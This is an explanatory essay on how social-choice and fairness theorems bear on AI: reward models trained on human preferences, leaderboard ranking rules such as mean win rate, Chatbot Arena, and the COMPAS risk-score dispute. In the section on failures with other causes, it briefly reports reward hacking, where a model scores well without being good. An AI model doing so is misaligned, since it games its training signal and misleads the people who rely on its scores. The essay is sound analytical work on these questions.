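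Better features would solve that problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found a more surprising problem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assumed that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward, which guarantees that at least one linear reward respects every unanimous preference. They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting, like a wide class of similar methods, can still choose a reward that ranks an answer above one that every annotator prefers. All of these methods can also contradict majority preferences, even when those preferences contain no cycle.

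This happens because the same weights must fit all the comparisons. If two answers have nearly the same features, the comparison between them has little influence on the weights, and other comparisons can shift the weights enough to reverse the ranking of those two answers. Ge and colleagues designed a different method, based on the Copeland rule, that follows both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities under their assumptions.

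Nasipuri and colleagues counted how often a reward model reverses majority preferences in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements meant to help people find common ground. The data contain 2,710 elections in which five people ranked four statements. The team sampled 500 elections at a time, represented each statement by 768 numbers from a text-embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward. This reward reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences. When they fitted a linear reward specifically to avoid reversals, the rates were 0.44 and 1.72 percent.

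So linear rewards with far fewer reversals exist, and the Bradley-Terry method doesn't find them. Cycles did not cause these reversals, since the team removed enough majority preferences to break every cycle before counting. It is less clear that the new method would do better on new statements, because the team counted reversals on the same statements they had used for fitting, and a model with 768 adjustable weights could easily overfit 500 small elections. Some of the reversed majorities were presumably three votes to two, which another five people might have overturned. A reversed unanimous preference is harder to dismiss as chance, though it happened in only about one case in 45. Many developers train the features with the weights, and these figures don't measure how often such models reverse majority preferences.

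### How often do annotators' preferences cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about cycles. It proves that, without ties, answers can be given scores that agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

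A simple version of the second result assumes three annotators who rank at random. We can divide 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, each with a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability that no group has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The theorem needs only one cycle among the roughly 4.5 million possible triples, so the probability of avoiding one is even lower.

Liu and colleagues went beyond random rankings to the Luce model. Each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so even the worst answer keeps some minimum chance of beating the best, however many answers there are. The number of annotators is also fixed, and the cycles in the theorem come from asking too few people. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers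 a to b with probability w_a/(w_a + w_b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with w = exp(r). If we ask enough people about a fixed list of answers with different weights, the majorities will follow the weights without cycles, and a reward model will describe the population perfectly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, a much stronger claim than they proved. A large population could still have cycles if it contains groups with opposing tastes. The Luce model leaves out such groups, so only data can show whether large populations have cycles.

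The closest measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators. Two panels of five professional designers compared the output of four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. Majority preferences contained a cycle on 6.2 to 15.0 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, against 21.1 percent for random rankings. The researchers also drew groups of five people from older datasets and found cycles in 10.7 percent of cases for sushi, 14.6 percent for films and 6.0 percent for photo-style AI images.

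These rates are much higher than the five cycles among 8,099 triples in national election surveys, even after allowing for the four triples in each set of four images. The small panel probably explains much of the gap. Nearly half of the designers' pairwise votes split three to two, and votes that close can easily produce a cycle by chance. Zhu and colleagues think the designers shared a weak common ordering, with much individual noise, and did not form opposing factions. If so, a larger panel would remove most of the cycles.

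Researchers studying chatbot answers have sometimes built preference cycles themselves. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a test using answers rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For each prompt, the experimenters picked three answers that each beat the next on a different quality, and labelled each pair by the quality that completed the cycle. This is a fair way to check whether a new kind of preference model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often annotators produce them.

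Language models that judge answers can produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to pooling many choices that each follow one of several consistent orderings, much as pooling the rankings of Condorcet's three voters produces a cycle. For anyone who wants to replace annotators with judges like those Zhu and colleagues tested, position bias and poor agreement with people are bigger problems than cycles. When the order of two images was swapped, the six judges chose the same position again in 44 to 87 percent of pairs. None of the six agreed with the designers' majority more than 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

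Cycles also limit how well any reward model can fit its data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell answers apart, and the other from inconsistent preferences that no scores can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can expose more of the second. In tests that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

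It would be a mistake to infer that cycles make richer features harmful. A reward model that gains new features and keeps the old ones can always give the new ones no weight, so its best possible fit cannot get worse. If the total error rises, the cause must lie in how the researchers fitted the scores or built the features. (Dong and colleagues also cite the theorem by Liu and colleagues as a result about a growing pool of annotators, when it is about a growing number of answers.)

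### Letting the model mix its answers

Some researchers respond to cycles by abandoning scores. In Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then look for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. For a fixed list of answers, voting theorists call the result a maximal lottery. If Condorcet's three voters judged three answers, the resulting language model would give each answer a third of the time.

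Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, Nash learning settles on a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by majority. Otherwise it mixes several answers, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences. But in the example with 55 and 45 people, A beats every other answer, so Nash learning would always give A, which 45 people rank last. The Borda count would choose B, which everyone ranks first or second. So although Nash learning handles cycles best, it can serve a minority worse than the Borda count when there is no cycle.

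Nash learning has other advantages. It achieves roughly the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible, and exact copies of an answer don't affect it. But according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can affect it, however close they are to the original.

### Answers are not a fixed list of candidates

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that preference training differs from an election in ways that change what the impossibility theorems imply for it. In an election, every voter can rank all of a fixed set of candidates, whereas annotators compare only a few of the answers a model could write. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model has to generalize from those few judgments to new answers, prompts and people.

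The objection is strongest against arguments that apply voting theorems directly to language models. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to annotators who vote on a system's behaviour. Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones, and also give at least two people the final say over some matter of their own. Both theorems are correct, but a developer who wants good answers to likely prompts does not need a rule that handles every possible set of rankings.

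Near-copies are a bigger problem without a fixed slate, because the list of answers depends on what some model happened to write. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores. They proved that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is not robust in this sense. They proposed weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then share the weight that one would have had alone. The method works only as well as the similarity measure someone chooses for it.

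Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard method gave romance the highest average score. With near-copies added, art came first. The weighted method gave about the same scores both times. So near-copies can change what a reward model favours. But the researchers built this example to show the effect, and they say it is not evidence of how common near-copies are in practice.

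### Failures with other causes

If a fault in a preference-trained model would remain even if one person with perfectly consistent tastes had supplied all the labels, voting theory cannot explain it.

Several of the best-known faults would remain even if a single annotator supplied every label, because they come from learning an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Dong and colleagues list careless labels, poor performance on prompts unlike the training data, and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without being good. They also cite Gao and others (2023), who measured how the reward model's scores diverge from true quality as training optimizes harder for those scores.

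Voting theory is also the wrong explanation for some cases where people do disagree. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and 55 percent of people prefer A. A correct Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward only 0.2 higher than B's. In the idealised account that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often, it will write A 55 percent of the time when β = 1 and 88 percent of the time when β = 10. In the second case B falls to 12 percent, even though 45 percent of people prefer it. A voting paradox can't be the cause, because with two answers there can be no cycle and no third answer to affect the result.

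### Applying the five checks

The evidence that these violations occur with realistic inputs is uneven. Linear reward models contradict unanimous preferences, and small panels produce preference cycles, at least when judging pictures. The effect of near-copies has appeared only in a constructed example.

Most of the measured effects are also small. Ignoring about 2 percent of unanimous preferences is a modest error, and many of the cycles would probably disappear with more annotators. The mixed reward model did favour a harmful answer on 25.1 percent of trick prompts, which is a large effect, but it came from conflicting instructions.

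Nobody loses much when B replaces A as a compromise. The Pell Grant example describes a serious loss, but it is hypothetical. Helping a user do something dangerous would also be serious, but Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their reward models.

The fourth check, whether anything will exploit the weak points, is more concerning. Training selects for answers with high scores, so a small error in the reward model can cause a large change in behaviour. Annotators can also help the answers they favour by insincerely marking down strong rivals, as voters can in a Borda election. A paid annotator who sees a few random pairs has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might try it.

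The timing suggests that the theorems did not predict these failures. Borda's faults were known long before chatbots, but Anthropic was already collecting helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately in 2022, and other researchers had described tricks that exploit the conflict between the two goals before Siththaranjan and colleagues connected them with the Borda count. That case comes closest to a failure the theorems explained afterwards, and even there the remedy was to keep track of the labelers' instructions. Whether cycles and near-copies harm deployed chatbots remains untested.

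## Do leaderboards change order when irrelevant models are added?

Developers and customers compare language models on leaderboards, which usually combine the results of many tasks into one ranking. A leaderboard works like an election in which the tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and each task ranks the models by score. Whether the voting theorems apply depends on how much of each task's result the organisers use.

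Many leaderboards rank models by their average score across tasks. A model that scores 80 percent on one task and 60 percent on another averages 70 percent whichever other models are included, so adding a model can't change the order of two existing ones. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averaging, because it concerns rules that use only rankings. The weakness of averaging is that it treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other, even if the tasks use different scales.

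Other leaderboards use only the order of the models on each task. The usual rule is mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats another model on a task. With m models and n tasks,

mean win rate = (wins over all opponents and all tasks) / (m × n).

Because m includes the model itself, even a model that wins every comparison scores below 1, but this does not affect the order. A model's wins on one task equal the number of models ranked below it, which is its Borda score for that task. Without ties, mean win rate therefore gives the same ranking as the Borda count and violates IIA in the same way.

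The best-known leaderboard to use mean win rate was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers released in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes the original goal as testing every language model the researchers could access, on many kinds of task, with metrics including accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

### A fourth model breaks a tie

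*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates Arrow's theorem for leaderboards that use only rankings. Mean win rate meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In their example, Zhang and Hardt rank three models on nine tasks, then add a fourth model without changing how any task ranks the first three.

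| Tasks | Order of three models | Order of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, which makes ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, which also makes ten. Both have a mean win rate of 10/27, and model 3 has 7/27. Model 4 then loses to model 1 on six tasks and to model 2 on all nine. Model 1 now has 16/36 and model 2 has 19/36, so model 2 leads. (Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for model 1. Four models on nine tasks produce 54 wins in total, and the figures add up to 54 only with 16. The conclusion stands either way.)

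Model 4 comes directly below model 2 on every task, so it is a slightly worse copy of model 2. Adding it helps model 2 just as C helped B in the earlier election example, and each further copy would widen the gap by three wins.

Majority voting would not fix this leaderboard because the models form a Condorcet cycle, in which model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four.

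### How far the order can move

Zhang and Hardt tested eleven leaderboards that used mean win rate, with models from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. On each leaderboard, they ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched the rest for the group whose addition would change that ranking the most.

HELM's accuracy leaderboard had 67 models, and the order of the top 13 changed considerably depending on which weaker models were included. On a leaderboard for the beauty of AI-generated images, four of the ten pairs of models in the top five changed order, and one model moved two places out of a possible four. On more than half of the eleven leaderboards, at least one model moved at least half the maximum possible number of places.

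These figures are worst cases. They show how much a hostile organiser, or a developer free to submit any number of weak models, could reshuffle the strong ones. Organisers don't normally pick weak models for this purpose, and adding one more model in the ordinary way would usually change the order much less.

Zhang and Hardt also asked whether leaderboards with more varied tasks are less stable. They measured variety with

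diversity = 1 − 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (n²(m³ − m)),

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over the n tasks and R̄ is the average of those sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the disagreements cancel out completely. In the nine-task example, the three sums are 17, 17 and 20, which gives 0.96.

They included seven leaderboards that average scores. Adding models to these can't change how the existing models rank, so they instead replaced some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This narrows the gaps between the models on that task without changing their expected order, which in effect gives the task less weight. They then searched for the mixture of weights that changed the overall ranking the most.

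More diverse leaderboards were much less stable. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54 percent of its model pairs could change order. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12 percent of its pairs could change order. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that could change order was 0.96 for leaderboards that average scores and 0.61 for those that use mean win rate.

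Much of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because the weights affect the ranking only when the tasks disagree. The search could also replace 99 percent or more of a task's answers, which practically deletes the task, and few people would call that an irrelevant change.

In a milder and more informative test, every task kept at least half of its correct answers. Only 13 percent of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, but one of the 100 models still moved by about 45 places. A rank in the middle of that leaderboard was evidently a poor measure of a model's quality.

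### When metrics vote

Some users care about speed as well as accuracy. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, therefore treat the metrics as voters. They use HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three models compare like this:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
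| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the search tried every set of three from six metrics with every trio of models, up to about 30,000 combinations per subject, and a single cycle was enough to count. In a broader test on groups of three to nine models, majority voting among the metrics gave a consistent ranking in 93.7 percent of cases, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings.

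Most of the cycles come from the choice of metrics. With three metrics, the results were:

| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so they rank models almost identically. If a panel of three metrics includes two of them, those two nearly always outvote the third. Such a panel avoids cycles because accuracy almost entirely determines the ranking, so it doesn't help a designer who wants speed to count.

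The cycle in formal logic seems unlikely to harm anyone. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it answers 0.08 seconds sooner and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, even though GPT-4 is right 65 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 only 40 percent. Anyone choosing between them would ignore the difference in length. The cycle arises because majority voting counts a trivial difference as much as a large one.

Averaging the models' ranks on the three metrics avoids cycles but violates IIA. In high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models this way and then added Llama 2. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model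 reversed the order of at least one pair.

Arrow's conditions become compatible if the metrics never produce certain combinations of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues tested three restrictions of this kind:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models lie along a line, perhaps from small to large, as parties do from left to right.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
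- Nearly identical rankings: no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

Under any of these restrictions, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, though the first two restrictions also require an odd number of metrics. At least one restriction held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 percent of the combinations of models and metrics the team tried.

The restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking. On OpenML, a collection of standard machine learning problems, the team compared seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only 4 of 80 datasets met a restriction, yet 40 had a consistent majority ranking, and on 61 one method beat each of the others. Someone who only wants to pick the best method therefore has a usable answer on about three-quarters of these datasets, even though the metrics conflict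 strongly.

### HELM goes back to averages

HELM's organisers originally ranked models by mean win rate because their tasks used different metrics, whose scores they could not sensibly average. In March 2025 they switched to mean score for their new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, which ranked 22 models on five tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they switched because mean win rate depends on which models take part and can be too sensitive to small changes in the scores.

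The first reason is the violation of IIA, so the people running a leading leaderboard saw it as a practical defect and changed the rule because of it. They kept using mean scores in later leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

Averaging scores brings back the problem of differing scales. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score on five long-document tasks. The best and worst models differ by 0.35 on one question-answering task but by only 0.066 on summarising novels, so the first task has about five times as much influence on the ranking. Llama 4 Scout had the best summarisation score but came eighth overall.

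Ranking the models by mean win rate instead, using the published scores and counting a tie as half a win, leaves GPT-4.1 in first place but moves Llama 4 Maverick from fifth to second and GPT-4.1 mini from second to fifth. Deleting any one model from the win-rate ranking sometimes ties two of the top five but never reverses their order. The choice between the two rules therefore mattered more here than the violation of IIA.

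Neither order is very reliable, though. On the published averages, the models in second to fifth place are only about one point apart, and each task had just 100 questions, so another sample of questions could easily have reordered these models.

### Which rule is hardest to cheat?

Customers look at leaderboards, so developers have a reason to train on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. The table gives the median over all models for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

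| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate, the rule HELM dropped, was by far the hardest to cheat. An average counts the full size of a gain on any task, so someone cheating can focus on the few tasks where the model can gain most. Mean win rate limits how much any one task can contribute, because a model can do no better on a task than beat every other model.

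Pairwise majority has the same limit and satisfies IIA, yet it gives much less protection. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 models and 57 tasks, and model R ranks first and model T last on every task. T's developer then trains it on 29 of the 57 tasks, so T ranks first on those and stays last on the other 28.

Under pairwise majority, T beats R by 29 tasks to 28, and it beats every other model by at least as much. Under mean win rate, T wins 51 percent of its contests and R still wins more than 99 percent, so T would have to train on all 57 tasks to overtake R. The results differ because mean win rate counts the 98 models that rank between R and T on the tasks where T is still last. IIA requires a rule to ignore those models, but here they are evidence that T is bad at nearly half of the tasks.

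This advantage is limited. The medians in the table include many weak models with little chance of coming first. Under mean win rate, 0.49 percent of models on BIG-Bench Hard could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.33 percent under pairwise majority. The gap is well within the margin of error, so mean win rate had no clear advantage over pairwise majority for models already close to the top.

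Gordienko and colleagues also kept the list of models fixed. As the nine-task example shows, a developer who can submit slightly worse copies of a model has another way to cheat mean win rate. Copies have no effect when models are ranked by an average. The 4,507 models came from only 718 accounts, so a single developer can submit several. Which rule is safer depends on whether a developer would find it easier to train on test questions or to submit many copies.

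The team also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no fast method works for every case unless P = NP. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both of these leaderboards, and a cheat can succeed without finding the set that takes the least effort.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from at least three options, any of which can win, and no single voter always decides, then some voter will sometimes do better by voting insincerely. This does not show that manipulation of leaderboards is inevitable, because the theorem is about voters who misreport their own preferences, and the tasks that act as voters on a leaderboard have no preferences to misreport. Instead, the developer of one candidate changes the ballots,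 which is closer to bribery.

Dictatorship, the theorem's one escape, would make cheating easier, because a cheat would need to train on only the task that decides the ranking. The theorem isn't needed to show that cheating can succeed, since a model that comes first on every task will top any leaderboard that respects unanimity. The rules differ only in how many tasks a model must win to reach the top.

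### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a human visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, which involved 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

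"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. It counts 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, when Meta was preparing to release Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every version is equally good. If each score has a standard error of σ, the best score is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two identical models, 1.5σ with ten, and about 2σ with 27.

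Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard error (σ) is about 11 points, and a developer who entered 27 identical copies could expect the best score to be about 22 points higher by chance.

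The paper also reports simulations of versions that differ in quality, but its figures conflict. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20. Part of any such gain is legitimate, because testing several versions and releasing the best one does give the developer a better model. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so their data can't show how much Meta gained.

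This advantage can be explained without any voting axiom. It would exist on a leaderboard with only two models, where Arrow's theorem does not apply, and under any rule that works from a limited number of votes. It also differs from the effect of clones, in which near-copies change the order of other models by taking part. Here the published score would still be too high if the copies were removed entirely. To remedy this, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting how many versions a company may test at once.

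Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. To measure how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model. On a set of prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, the version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5 percent of the time, and the version trained on 70 percent Arena data beat it 49.9 percent of the time. The two versions scored about the same on the MMLU benchmark, at 66.5 and 65.9 percent. An AI judge decided the contests instead of human visitors, but the result suggests that a company can climb this leaderboard without making its model better at much else.

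Removing old models comes closer to violating an axiom. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The organisers had published a policy in December 2024 letting them retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer or cheaper alternatives met certain conditions. Some removals are unavoidable because a company stops offering the model, but Singh and colleagues argue that many of the removals did not fit the policy.

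Removing models matters because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each model one fixed strength. That works if the prompts stay similar, but the mix changed. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A model that left early has a score based on old prompts, and its contests still affect the scores of the models that remain.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through changed the order of the other three. The models competed on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. When D stayed to the end, its later wins lowered B's score. When D was removed halfway, B's early wins over D still counted, without the later losses. Removing models can also split the rest into groups that have never been compared, either directly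 or through shared opponents, in which case the votes do not determine how the groups rank against each other.

So the order of A, B and C can depend on whether D stays in the contests, much as Arrow's dead candidate could affect the choice among the survivors. But the researchers chose the win rates in the simulation, and the problem could be fixed without a new voting rule, by retesting the old models on current prompts or leaving their outdated contests out of the calculation. The distortions on Chatbot Arena with the best evidence are private testing and unequal access to data. Both came from what the organisers allowed companies to do, and no voting rule would have prevented them.

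## Did the fairness theorems foresee the harms of risk scores?

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices use risk scores to help decide whom to detain, treat or investigate. Two theorems show that if the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score can't be fair to both groups by every common standard. These fairness theorems guarantee a violation on nearly every real data set, whereas Arrow's theorem guarantees one only on some inputs, which may never arise. This makes the fairness theorems good candidates for results that predicted real harm.

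### Three rates that cannot all match

Suppose a court labels each defendant high risk or low risk, and researchers later check who reoffended. Three rates describe how well the labels did:

- False positive rate (FPR): among people who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label.
- False negative rate (FNR): among people who reoffended, the share with a low-risk label.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): among people with a high-risk label, the share who reoffended.

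Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected these rates through the base rate p, the share of a group who reoffend. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of them have the high-risk label. The other (1 − p)N do not reoffend, but (1 − p)N × FPR of them have the label too. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels for every correct one. Putting the two counts in that proportion and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

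FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have the high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
| Have the high-risk label | 500 | 300 |
| Have the label but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
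| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 30% | 13% |

The high-risk label has the same positive predictive value in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get it if they belong to group 1. A designer can choose which rate differs. For example, the false positive rates would match if the court missed a larger share of the reoffenders in group 1, or if it accepted different positive predictive values.

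Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities. It has three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

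A score can meet calibration and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y is the average for those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

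Neither exception helps much in practice. If base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions but is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only when the data nearly fit one of the exceptions. Their theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's intuition.

### COMPAS

The best-known dispute about fair risk scores began before either theorem appeared. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as high risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its counts give these rates:

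| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, which is a claim about PPV. Other researchers who defended the tool showed that it was well calibrated. The two sides used different measures, and the table above supports both.

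Kleinberg and colleagues released their paper that September, and Chouldechova's followed. Both papers discuss the dispute in their introductions, so the theorems did not predict it. The imbalance had also been found earlier. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, in which a different tool wrongly rated 42.7 percent of African American men and 27.7 percent of white men as high risk.

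The theorems instead explained why both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right, and why no adjustment to COMPAS would satisfy them both. Chouldechova's identity also helps show how much of the FPR gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, at the overall levels in ProPublica's data (61 and 37 percent), the FPR would be 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points. The other five points arose mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of black reoffenders and only 52 percent of white ones, a difference that neither theorem requires.

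Chouldechova calculated that for COMPAS to have had equal false positive rates and equal positive predictive values for black and white defendants, it would have had to miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders.

Critics of COMPAS took the theorems as further evidence against it. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* describes the bias as an inevitable result of the test's design. In January 2017, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's piece of the same title told defence lawyers that the new research supported a racial bias challenge. Anyone who designs a score for equal PPVs does accept unequal error rates. But the theorems apply to every imperfect score and every fallible judge, so they can't show that COMPAS is worse than whatever would replace it, and a prosecutor could cite them just as easily to defend the score.

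The fairness theorems came too late for the main court case. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant, Loomis, and upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The ruling mentioned the controversy over the tool, as the Washington Post (2016) noted, but the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues did not appear until two months later. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2017, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study indicates racial bias skews criminality risk assessment tool*.

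ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores but not the decisions that judges based on them, so its figures don't measure how much time anyone spent in jail because of the scores. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple hypothetical rule that gives everyone with a high-risk label a longer sentence. Under this rule, among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and an extra year for a high-risk label, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not.

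*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's data set had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2 percent to 45.1. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding survives. But the lower base rate reduces the PPV, the share of defendants labeled high-risk who reoffended, from 61 percent to about 52.

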